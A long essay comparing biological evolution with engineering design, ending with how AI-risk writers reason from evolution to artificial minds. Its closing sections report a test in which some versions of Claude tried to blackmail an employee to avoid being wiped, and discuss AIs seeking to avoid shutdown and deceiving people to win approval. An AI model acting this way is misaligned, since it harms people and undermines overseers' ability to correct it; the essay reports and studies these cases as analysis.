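Chomsky and Dennett agree that the capacity for language is largely inborn, but they disagree about how it arose. *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, a section of Dennett's book, quotes Chomsky's 1972 remark that attributing language to natural selection has "no substance" beyond a belief that some natural explanation exists. Chomsky also suggested that a creature like us might have few or no physically possible alternatives to human grammar, which would have left little for selection to act on. In 1988 he speculated that a single mutation had made it possible to form an unlimited number of sentences, and that the physics of complex brains might account for other features of language.

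His later work makes this more plausible. He and the computer scientist Robert Berwick reduced the core of grammar to a single operation, Merge, which joins two items and can then join the result to something else. Merge can join "the" and "dog" into a phrase, then join that phrase to "saw", and so on without limit. If the inborn part of grammar is that simple, it contains little design to explain. Gould supported Chomsky on biological grounds. He thought the brain had grown for other reasons and that language was a side effect of its size.

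Dennett replied that an organ may begin as a side effect and still become an adaptation, once selection improves it for its new use. Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural language and natural selection*, the published version of their MIT paper, compared grammar in this respect to the echolocation of bats. Chomsky allowed for something similar in his letter to The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that organs that developed for one purpose can become available for another, and that selection "may refine them further". Maynard Smith welcomed this as agreement that natural selection must ultimately explain language, which is more than Chomsky had said. The remaining dispute is over how intricate the inborn capacity for language is, because the case for selection is stronger if that capacity has many special parts that work together.

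In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel went beyond criticising natural selection and argued that physical science cannot explain subjective experience. First Things' *On not explaining consciousness* describes how he extended this argument. If science can't explain experience, it can't fully explain the living things that have it, and therefore can't fully explain the universe they belong to. As an atheist, Nagel proposed that the universe has a natural tendency to develop towards certain goals, rather than appealing to God. Orr also reviewed this book, and was no more persuaded by Nagel than he had been by Dennett.

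Dennett would explain experience the way he explained purpose, as the result of steps so small that no one could identify the first. That approach shows that evolution doesn't need a first conscious animal whose parents had no experience. But Nagel doubts that changes in brains and behaviour ever add up to experience, and the approach doesn't show that they do. Dennett thought that an account of everything a mind can do would be complete, while Nagel thinks it would leave out experience, the main thing to be explained.

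Nagel's alternative has a serious weakness of its own. If nature tends towards minds, it should have some observable effect, perhaps by making certain mutations more common than we would expect from chemistry. Nagel did not say what the effect was or how anyone could measure it.

### Whether "skyhook" settles anything

Gould called the contrast between cranes and skyhooks "a rhetorical stick for beating pluralists into line". The word "skyhook" is loaded. Dennett compared skyhooks to the gods that ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to rescue a hero, and he said they were impossible, so a critic who accepts the label concedes the argument.

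But Dennett defines a skyhook as a "mind-first" exception to the rule that design comes from mindless processes, and most of these critics' proposals don't fit that definition. Neutral mutation, developmental constraint and meteors are all mindless. The order in Kauffman's networks is mindless too, but it isn't a crane, because selection did not produce the mathematics behind it. A proposal can therefore be neither a crane nor a skyhook, so calling it "not a crane" doesn't count against it.

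Dennett's definition of a skyhook doesn't fit Chomsky either, since he looked to physics for an explanation. Yet Dennett's summary of the chapter on language describes Chomsky as "holding out for the human mind as a skyhook". Dennett's real complaint was that Chomsky discouraged attempts to explain how the language organ arose. That may be a fair criticism, but doubting that we will find an explanation isn't the same as claiming that a mind came first.

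Nagel's view is harder to classify. The natural tendency he proposes involves no miracle and no designer, so no mind comes first. But a universe that tends toward goals is not "motiveless", and Dennett requires design to come from motiveless processes. On a strict reading of the definition, then, Nagel's principle is a skyhook. Calling it one only restates his disagreement with Dennett, and the lack of evidence for such a tendency is a better reason to reject it.

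Dennett knew that the word "skyhook" could be misused. In *Chomsky Contra Darwin* he describes how the behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain all learning by reward. When critics said minds were more complicated, Skinner's followers dismissed them as enemies of science. Dennett says the best of these critics only thought the mind contained many more cranes. Others have since used the word against Dennett's own ideas. *Darwinian evolution for culture*, a blog post, answers a writer who had called memes a skyhook for people whose genetic explanations had failed.

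### Which claims Design Space needs

The idea of Design Space doesn't depend on most traits being adaptations, since it already allows for drift. Even if Gould's criticism held for most traits of most animals, organisms and artifacts would still share one history.

Dennett's argument also doesn't need selection to be the only source of design. Useful order may come from physics or from the mathematics of networks, provided that no mind had to supply it. But it does depend on the claim that design has a natural history, and that this history was mindless until minds evolved. Gould, Orr and Kauffman don't dispute that claim. Chomsky's proposals are compatible with it, and of these critics only Nagel denies it.

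The biologists' evidence weakens one premise of Dennett's argument, that design takes work. Kauffman's networks suggest that some useful organisation takes little work, and the ring in the fungal pump became more intricate without working any better. So nobody can estimate how much R and D went into a thing from its complexity alone.

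## Whether foresight sets artifacts apart from organisms

Someone can grant that natural selection designed the eagle's wing but object that selection works so differently from an engineer that "design" has a different meaning in biology than in engineering. Dennett partly agreed, and in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* he named two important ways in which natural selection is not like a clever engineer.

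### Two differences Dennett concedes

Engineers usually improve a machine by starting with one that works fairly well, bending a jaw upwards a little or moving a part across, and seeing whether it helps. Natural selection can't do this. Dennett says that evolution "can't fix anything, except by selecting and discarding". A molecule can't be bent much, so improving it means making a nearly identical one and discarding the old one.

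This limits what natural selection explains. If a customer orders a green car and finds one waiting at the dealer's, the order explains why a green car is there, but not why that particular car is green. Somebody at the factory could explain that. Similarly, selection explains why the animals alive today have good eyes, but not why any individual animal has them. If the dealer had resprayed a red car to fill the order, the order would also explain why that particular car is green.

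The second difference is foresight. Engineers know that two systems may each work well alone but interfere with each other when combined. They can't predict every such side effect, so they isolate the systems and try to give each part a single job. Natural selection doesn't favour this precaution. Variation produces many poorly insulated designs, and most fail because their parts interfere with each other. In a few, the interactions happen to help, so organisms are full of parts that do several things at once. Dennett found an example in human engineering too, a portable printer whose batteries fitted inside its roller. He also noted that the kidney is quite separate from the heart, and that without some such separation nobody could work out what an organ does.

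In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used selection to design an artifact, a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. He took a chip whose cells could be rewired by software, tried random settings on the chip itself, and bred from those that did best. After several thousand generations he had a circuit that worked. It did worse when he disabled certain cells, even though they had no wiring through which they could affect the output. They presumably acted through some physical side effect that an engineer would have tried to suppress. The circuit also did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

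Thompson's circuit is an artifact, but it has the untidiness Dennett describes in organisms. Dennett's two differences therefore distinguish two ways of designing, and a person can use either to make a machine.

### Fodor on what selection is for

Jerry Fodor thought the gap was much wider. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996), he argued that the meaning of thoughts is quite different from anything natural selection can provide. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007), starting from Gould and Lewontin's spandrels.

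A dome on arches always has spandrels, but we can still call them a by-product because the architect had the dome in mind when choosing the arches. Breeders have minds too, so we can ask them which trait they are breeding for. Natural selection has no mind, so when two traits always occur together, Fodor saw nothing that could make it true that selection favoured one and not the other. He asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings, and said he knew of no theory that could answer the question.

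If he was right, eyes aren't literally for seeing, and only artifacts have purposes. But two traits can be separated without a mind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and Prospect's *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini* answers that only the pumping helps an animal survive. Elliott Sober had made the point in 1984 with a child's toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small, and a small ball painted red would get there too.

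A similar test of camouflage sometimes occurs naturally. Snowshoe hares turn white in winter, and when snow comes late they are white against brown ground. Marketa Zimova and colleagues (2016), in *High fitness costs of climate change-induced camouflage mismatch*, tracked wild hares in Montana and found that a complete mismatch cut a hare's chance of surviving the week by up to seven per cent. White fur helps because it matches the snow, since it is a handicap when it doesn't match the background. The same question about polar bears has an answer too, though it is harder to get.

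Breeders also face the problem of traits that occur together. Fodor himself described a long experiment in which researchers bred foxes only for tameness, but the foxes also developed floppy ears and patches of white fur. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, treats breeding as a special case of ordinary selection. A dog's chance of reproducing depends on human tastes, much as another animal's may depend on the tastes of its predators.

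Fodor was right about a narrower point, that thoughts can draw finer distinctions than selection can. An architect can choose an arch because it holds up the dome, or because a patron likes arches, and build exactly the same arch. Selection can separate two traits only if they would have different effects in some circumstances. Dennett replied in *Granny versus mother nature* with his usual argument that meaning arose by small steps. That argument concerns how minds came to draw such distinctions, and someone who rejects it can still accept that hearts are for pumping.

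### Lewens on choosing and improving

The philosopher of science Tim Lewens accepted Darwin's theory, but in *Organisms and Artifacts* he argued that it is a mistake to see natural selection as the counterpart of a designer's intentions. An intention can act on one object, as when a carpenter shortens the leg of a wobbly table. Selection is a statistical fact about a population, and it requires that the members differ. Dennett had noticed the same thing when he said that selection can't fix anything. He treated it as one exception within a good analogy, while Lewens took it as a reason to look for the analogy elsewhere.

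In a review of the book, Wouters retells a case in which a trait is useful but was not selected for that use. Some orange moths are easy to see against the trees they rest on. Then a new chemical plant covers the trees in orange powder, and the moths multiply because their colour now hides them. All the moths are orange, so the colour was not selected over any other for hiding them. Anyone who defines a trait's function as whatever it was selected for must deny that hiding the moths is a function of their colour.

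Lewens thinks organisms and artifacts do share the gradual accumulation of useful traits. Selection doesn't guarantee this, since clay crystals can compete and leave copies without becoming steadily better at anything. Improvements accumulate only if better variants are also more likely to produce still better ones, and they rarely are when every part affects every other, as in Kauffman's chaotic networks. Engineers separate the parts of a machine for much the same reason. So evolution can't get very far without some of the insulation between parts that Dennett credited to foresight.

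Lewens also thinks that intentions explain less about good artifacts than people suppose, since bad watchmakers intend to make good watches too. Calling the successful ones geniuses doesn't explain their success. Their work often involves selection. An engineer imagines several shapes for a wing and rejects most of them, tests models of the rest in a wind tunnel, and sells the design that does best to aircraft makers. Each stage favours whatever does well at that stage, so if the wind tunnel imitates the sky poorly, the engineer will end up with a wing that works well in the tunnel but not necessarily in flight.

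He doesn't claim that all design works like this. Sometimes an engineer knows what each part does and can deduce that a certain combination will work. And where there is selection, the candidates are seldom random. A composer stuck on a phrase doesn't try notes at random until one sounds right. But even when variation is well directed and all the candidates are sensible, something still has to choose among them.

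The analogy misleads more seriously when people expect it to predict the history of technology. If villagers copy whichever stone tool skins animals best, the tool has something like offspring, but a car made in 2003 is not the offspring of one made in 2002, because both came off the same production line. A new artifact can also borrow from any number of older ones, so Lewens doubts that anyone will find Mendel-like laws of inheritance for technology. Wouters complained that the book never lists the similarities that remain despite these differences. But its account of research as a series of selections suggests where to look for foresight. A designer has foresight to the extent that the candidate designs are better than random ones and a cheap test can replace expensive use.

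### Organisms that maintain themselves

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson (2013) includes Dennett among those who treat living things as machines engineered by selection. He argues that a machine serves the ends of its maker or user, while an organism acts to keep itself going. For him, the important difference is this one in how they exist, rather than any difference in how they were designed.

The parts of an organism also make and repair one another, while a machine has to be assembled by someone from parts that already exist. An embryo has to stay alive while its organs are forming, and the whole affects the parts as they grow. No machine adjusts its own parts in this way. Experiments on newts in the 1940s produced embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which had fewer but much larger cells. Their kidney ducts were the normal size, even though they had only one to three cells around them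 instead of the usual three to five.

Nicholson adds that a thermostat still exists when switched off, whereas an organism can't stop working without falling apart. Most organisms, unlike most machines, do have to keep working to stay intact, but the claim is too strong as a rule for all of them. Clinics have kept human embryos frozen for years with almost no activity inside them, and some have later grown into healthy children.

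Nicholson's distinction therefore holds for the organisms and machines we know, but it doesn't depend on foresight. He says that if engineers built a living cell from scratch, and it then maintained and repaired itself, it would act on its own behalf despite its artificial origin. His distinction would therefore group the cell with organisms, even though engineers had planned every detail of it. The distinction is a good objection to calling an organism an artifact without qualification, but not to a shared Design Space, which concerns how designs come about.

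### The termite mound and the church

Dennett returned to the subject in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where he compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona. Their clusters of towers look remarkably alike in his photographs. No termite has a plan of the mound. Each one responds to what it meets nearby, and together they build a structure with walls and air passages. Gaudí, by contrast, planned the church before it was built. He made drawings and models, explained his reasons, and gave orders to people who gave orders to others.

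The termites, like Turing's machine, have competence without comprehension. There are good reasons for the way they build, but no termite understands them. Gaudí had reasons and could state them. Dennett thinks cases range continuously from blind trial to design by somebody who understands the problem. He also argues that Gaudí's kind of design must have grown out of the termites' kind, since no neuron in Gaudí's brain understood churches.

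Even Gaudí left some of the design work to a physical process without comprehension. To find good shapes for the arches of another church, he hung strings from a ceiling and attached small bags of shot, weighted in proportion to the loads. Gravity pulled the strings into curves, which he turned upside down. He understood why this would work, but he didn't have to calculate the curves.

Traditional boats are an intermediate case. The French philosopher Alain wrote in 1908 that fishermen in Brittany copied their boats from other boats, and that a badly made one sank before anybody could copy it. So, he said, "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". The biologists Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, compared canoes from different Polynesian islands and found that features affecting how a canoe sailed had changed more slowly than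 its decorations. We would expect this if canoes with bad hulls were lost at sea and the quality of the carving made no difference. But builders who understood hulls would also have left good ones alone, so the finding doesn't show that the builders lacked this understanding.

Dennett's example at the other end is the program that controls a lift, whose engineers have to anticipate every situation. The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee, on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd*, objects that a lift is an unusually simple case. Nobody designed Wikipedia or a bank's computer system from the top down. Programmers assembled them from older pieces over decades, and many rival versions died out. Lee concludes that software evolves much as bacteria do. But each programmer who changed such a system usually had a reason for the change and some idea of its effect, so a system without a single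 designer can still be the product of a great deal of foresight, contributed in small amounts by many people.

Lee quotes Dennett's remark that top-down computer research has found many of the same paths to good design as blind evolution. If so, researchers and evolution at least sometimes solve the same problems, despite differing greatly in foresight.

### A wheel that got faster

Dennett's range of cases leaves open where most human technology belongs. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They asked people to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Two things affected the wheel's speed. It turned more easily with the weights close to the hub, and it got a better start if they were slightly out of balance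 in the right direction.

There were fourteen chains of five people. Each person had five tries, and the next person then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. From the first person in a chain to the last, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour to about 146, nearly three-quarters of the way to the best possible speed of 154.

The researchers also showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. The last people in the chains did no better than the first, although they were making much faster wheels. In another set of chains, each person could also write down a theory for the next, but their wheels were no faster than those from the chains without theories. Most of the theories mentioned only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory tried a narrower range of arrangements and understood the other factor less well.

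A partial replication by François Osiurak and colleagues (2021), *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, found instead that understanding did improve along the chains as the wheels got faster. They argue that people reason about how a tool works when they copy it, and don't simply keep what succeeds. Their result makes it unsafe to say that technology normally improves without understanding. But it doesn't show that the understanding caused the improvement, because people who inherit a fast wheel also have a better example to learn from.

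Both experiments made selection easy. The researchers had already designed the wheel, decided which parts could move, and given participants an exact measure of success after every try. Participants only had to find good positions for four weights. Technical reasoning probably matters more when somebody has to decide what to vary. Evidence from outside the laboratory also points to partial understanding. Jacob Harris and colleagues (2021) questioned Hadza bow makers in Tanzania for *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* and found that they knew about some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others.

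### AlphaEvolve

Some computer systems now make the mixture of foresight and selection in design easy to see, because they propose changes and test them in separate steps. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a program to improve and an automatic test that scores any version of it. The system gives a language model some of the best versions so far and prompts it to change the code. It then runs each new version, stores it with its score, and uses the better ones as starting points for the next round.

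One of AlphaEvolve's results is a faster way to multiply certain matrices, the grids of numbers that much of computing depends on. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of two-by-two matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

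Unlike random mutations to a program's characters, which nearly always break it, the language model's proposals look sensible because the model has learned from a great deal of human code. But the proposals still have to be tested to find out which ones work. In *AlphaEvolve*, Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) found that accumulating improvements and making better proposals both helped. The system did worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and also when it used only a small language model.

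Later systems use more knowledge to generate their proposals. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, released in September 2025, found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after testing only about 150 programs. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues go further in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) and keep training the language model on its own attempts at the problem, so its next proposals depend on its earlier failures.

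The foresight in these systems is limited by the problem people choose and the test they write. Anything the test leaves out has no effect on which programs survive. As in the case of Lewens's wind tunnel, a high score indicates a useful result only as far as the test resembles the real task.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Training begins with weights that are mostly random. The computer measures the error in the network's answers, then works out for every weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This is the slope of the error for that weight. The computer then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

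new weight = old weight − *η* × slope

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2, its slope is 3 and *η* is 0.1, the new weight is 1.7. The computer repeats this many thousands of times with different examples.

This is quite unlike natural selection in the first of Dennett's two respects. The computer repeatedly corrects one network instead of discarding it and trying a slightly different one. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program also used its own errors to adjust its weights. In a network with a million weights, a small step straight down the slope reduces the error, on average, more than a thousand times as much as a step of the same length along a random line, even when the computer picks the better of the line's two directions. Yet finding the slopes for all million weights takes only a few times as much computing as running the network once.

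In the second respect, training is much closer to natural selection. The slopes describe only what would happen near the present weights, so they don't indicate where a series of steps will lead. The basic procedure also doesn't require the network's parts to stay separate. *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah and colleagues (2020), describes a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. An engineer would be unlikely to give one part all those jobs. Like Thompson's circuit, the trained network is hard to take apart and understand.

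Engineers use foresight when they set up training, choosing the network's overall structure, the examples and the measure of error. They also select, by starting many training runs and abandoning the ones that go badly. Lee therefore describes deep learning as a mixture, in which people design the structure and the behaviour evolves. "Evolves" is a loose word for repeated correction, but he is right that nobody writes the behaviour down in advance.

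### Kind, degree or reach

Training shows that a process can repair a design without being able to look ahead, so one of Dennett's two differences can occur without the other. Such a process would be hard to fit into a scheme with only two categories, mindless selection and intelligent design.

Foresight also comes in degrees. Natural selection has none, and Gaudí had a lot. Wheel-makers who know half of what matters fall between them, as do programs whose proposals draw on what people have already written. Having no foresight is different from having a little, but the difference is small and doesn't give us a point at which real design begins.

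A difference in degree can still have very large effects, most of all on which designs a process can reach. Fodor's winged pigs are a good example. Nobody thinks that they once existed and died out. A flying pig would need wings, different muscles, less weight and a new metabolism, most of them at the same time. Natural selection can't reach that design through a long series of useless intermediate pigs.

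Suppose a better design needs two genetic changes, and either of them alone is fatal. If each occurs in one birth in a million, both occur together in one birth in a trillion, so a species with a million births a year would have to wait a million years on average. If one of the changes were useless on its own but not fatal, it might spread by luck and be present when the other arrived, and the wait could be much shorter. An engineer can draw both changes into the same plan, because the half-finished plan doesn't have to work.

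The best reason for saying that foresight sets some artifacts apart is that it lets designers pass through stages that would fail in use, provided they understand the problem well enough to predict that the finished design will work. Where they don't, they have to build things and test them, and their work looks much more like selection. Foresight therefore matters most for designs that are useless until nearly complete, and much less for something like the wheel, where anyone could make a small change and time the result.

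## How AI risk writers reason from evolution to artificial minds

Natural selection and an engineer may reach different designs, but both produce things that random assembly almost never would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded a research institute concerned with advanced AI, built a general theory on this similarity. In 2008 he wrote blog posts about what he called "optimization processes", meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. The possibilities may be designs, as when someone invents a machine, or futures, as when someone makes a plan.

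His example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave the car without air conditioning. The car could be better, but its designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that run.

### A measure in bits

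*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a number. Yudkowsky ranks all the possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of the process, then counts those at least as good as the one it reached:

bits = log<sub>2</sub>(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

If a process reaches the best of 1,024 designs, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. If it reaches the fourth best, four designs are at least as good, counting itself, so it has exerted 8 bits. Each further bit halves the share of designs that are at least as good, so 20 bits is enough to reach about the top one in a million.

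*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes natural selection, brains and AI programs in the same terms, as Dennett's Design Space does. Yudkowsky treats natural selection as a process that "prefers" efficient replicators, while human beings have more complex preferences. He concedes that this is an approximation, because neither has consistent preferences. Male side-blotched lizards, for instance, come in three types, each of which outcompetes one of the others for mates and loses to the third. A population that cycles through the three types isn't moving up any single ranking, so nobody can measure its optimization in bits.

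Yudkowsky also avoids Dennett's problem of finding a single measure of design, because his scale is always relative to the preferences of a particular process. But the score depends on which possibilities one counts. If someone has already thrown out the worst 1,008 of the 1,024 designs, picking the best of the remaining 16 takes only 4 bits, although the result is the same.

The measure leaves out the copying and history that Dennett emphasised. A photocopier that reproduces *Hamlet* hits as small a target as Shakespeare did, though Shakespeare did the R and D. A reader commenting on *Optimization* raised a similar difficulty, saying he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but at best a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of processes rather than individual optimizers, since a nuclear power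 plant takes an economy and a history of science. That reply takes history into account, but the measure still doesn't show how much of a result came from earlier work.

The measure in bits doesn't reflect speed either. Opening a combination lock with ten dials counts as about 33 bits, whether the thief can hear each dial click or has to try every setting. Another reader pointed out that trying everything would usually score best on such a measure. Yudkowsky responded by dividing by the resources used, and he defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many kinds of problem. In his terms, a crane makes a process more efficient without necessarily raising the number of bits.

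He also argued that a highly optimized object is strong evidence of an optimizer. Explorers who found superconducting cables in alien machinery could infer that something had optimized them without knowing what the electricity was for, much as Dennett's visitor could learn a good deal from a clam-rake. A reader correctly objected that the number of bits of optimization isn't enough to establish whether there was an optimizer. By the law of likelihood, if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there wasn't one.

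### Blind selection did it, so engineers can

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers should expect to build intelligent machines because evolution had already produced intelligence several times. Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom examined two versions of this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

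In one version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take by counting nerve cells, mostly in insects. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 10<sup>5</sup> nerve cells each makes 10<sup>24</sup>, which they raised to 10<sup>25</sup> to cover other animals. Simulating these cells through a billion years of evolution within a single year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by not evolving immune systems, or by not repeating mutations that always kill, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether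 the reduction would be a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

The other version claims only that if a blind search found intelligence, then finding it can't be extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom raised a more basic doubt about this. Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the planets that have life, any intelligent beings would still find that evolution had produced them. Since the planets where intelligence didn't evolve have no observers, we may not be able to infer from our own evolution how hard it was. This is called an observation selection effect.

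Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times more likely than tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist. That makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you see the room number, so the two effects cancel out.

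On the self-indication assumption, our existence favours easy evolution over the one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> kind by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to inferring so much about biology from our existence alone. The self-sampling assumption doesn't support this inference, so anyone who prefers it has to find evidence that the selection effect can't distort.

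Intelligence that evolved outside our own line of descent is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our ancestors had to evolve whatever human intelligence requires, or we wouldn't be here, but our existence didn't depend on octopuses becoming intelligent. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved memory and tool use separately, so it is probably not extremely hard to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. But all these animals inherited their nerve cells from the same ancestor, so the evolution of nerve cells may have required extraordinary luck. Getting from something like a crow's intelligence to ours may also have required luck.

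The timing of human evolution is evidence of how many hard steps it required. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to spread out evenly over the habitable period, however hard each one is. If there are *n* of them, the chance that the last one comes within the first fraction *f* of the period is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. Human beings appeared when about four-fifths of the Earth's habitable period had passed. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 per cent. With fifty, it is about one in 70,000. So human intelligence probably didn't depend on dozens of hard steps. But one or two would be enough to make it extremely rare, and the timing isn't evidence of how hard they were.

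The argument that artificial minds are feasible depends partly on Dennett's claim that human minds arose without a skyhook. If a skyhook had produced them, their existence would not be evidence of what engineers can do. The argument also requires that evolution's success was not a fluke, and that engineers have either enormous resources or a better method than evolution's.

Direct evidence has now made this argument much less important. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents had learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they began with the results of a search that evolution and culture had already carried out,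 and nobody had to rerun evolution to build them. Dennett's observation that copying takes little work explains more of their abilities than any estimate of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

### A dot in the space of possible minds

Yudkowsky's second argument is about what artificial minds might want. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he draws the possible minds as a large sphere and all of humanity as a tiny dot inside it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. The minds that people might become surround the dot, and the rest of the sphere holds all other minds. He puts natural selection outside the sphere, in a larger space of optimization processes. He compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Because it covers nearly everything in the sphere, he considers it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will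 do.

He supports the warning with a calculation. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about two to the trillionth power possible minds, and any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. But a generalisation with a good reason behind it can be true of any number of cases. For example, no mind that runs as a computer program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, because no program can do that.

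Yudkowsky also says that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share the molecular machine that supplies their cells with energy. Phil Goetz, a reader, answered that this machine is only a building block. Every English text uses the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as software and argues that the space is infinite. But infinitely many programs can do the same thing, so infinitely many minds need not have infinitely many different aims.

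The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim more precise in 2012 with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom was claiming that such a mind is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

Nearly every volume in Dennett's Library of Babel is gibberish, but hardly any book in a public library is, because people write books by reading and adapting other books. Engineers don't pick minds at random either, so the minds they build may be unlike most possible minds. Bostrom allowed for this, and noted that we might predict an AI's goals if its designers succeeded in giving it the goals they intended, or if it inherited them from the human it was copied from.

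Today's language models inherit a lot from people, some of it unwelcome. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some versions of Claude tried to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. They found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and less often after training on new stories in which AIs behave well.

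The argument from range uses little of Dennett's case. It requires a space of possible minds, but not a common history among existing minds. That history weakens the argument, because copying keeps new designs close to old ones. A single Design Space therefore isn't enough to show that artificial minds will want strange things. Yudkowsky also needs a reason to think that the process of making them tends to go wrong.

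Minds with different final goals may still share some aims. Bostrom expected many of them to seek resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. These aims are similar to Dennett's forced moves, which independent searches are likely to find. They also make unfamiliar goals more dangerous, because a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could still compete with people for electricity.

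### Contraception, ice cream and training

For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced humans, who use contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use such examples to argue that AIs will end up with aims their designers didn't want. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors get enough calories when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey. Chemists have since made sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories, and people buy it for that reason. Our ancestors had evolved to like sweetness itself rather than calories, but this hardly mattered until people could separate the two.

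AI training raises a problem closely related to Fodor's puzzle about traits that always occur together. Like selection, training can separate two goals only if they lead to different behaviour. Suppose one AI wants to help people and another wants their approval. If both behave identically throughout training, nothing favours the first. They may behave very differently later, if the second becomes able to win approval by deceiving people.

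Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 with a simple video game. They trained a program to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is a poor guide to what AI training does. Selection acts on genes, and the human genome, with about three billion letters, is much too short to specify the brain's hundred trillion or so connections. Genes can set up a brain that learns, along with some built-in rewards such as the pleasure of sweet food. Each person's particular wants then develop through learning. Training an AI adjusts its network's connections directly, so Pope thinks we should compare it with learning during a person's lifetime.

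He applied this to ice cream, another of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. People who love ice cream grew up eating it, and their brains rewarded them each time, so it is hardly surprising that they came to like it. They were not trained on the savannah and then released into a supermarket. On this view, the example shows that a learner comes to want what its rewards reinforce, and an AI's designers choose its rewards.

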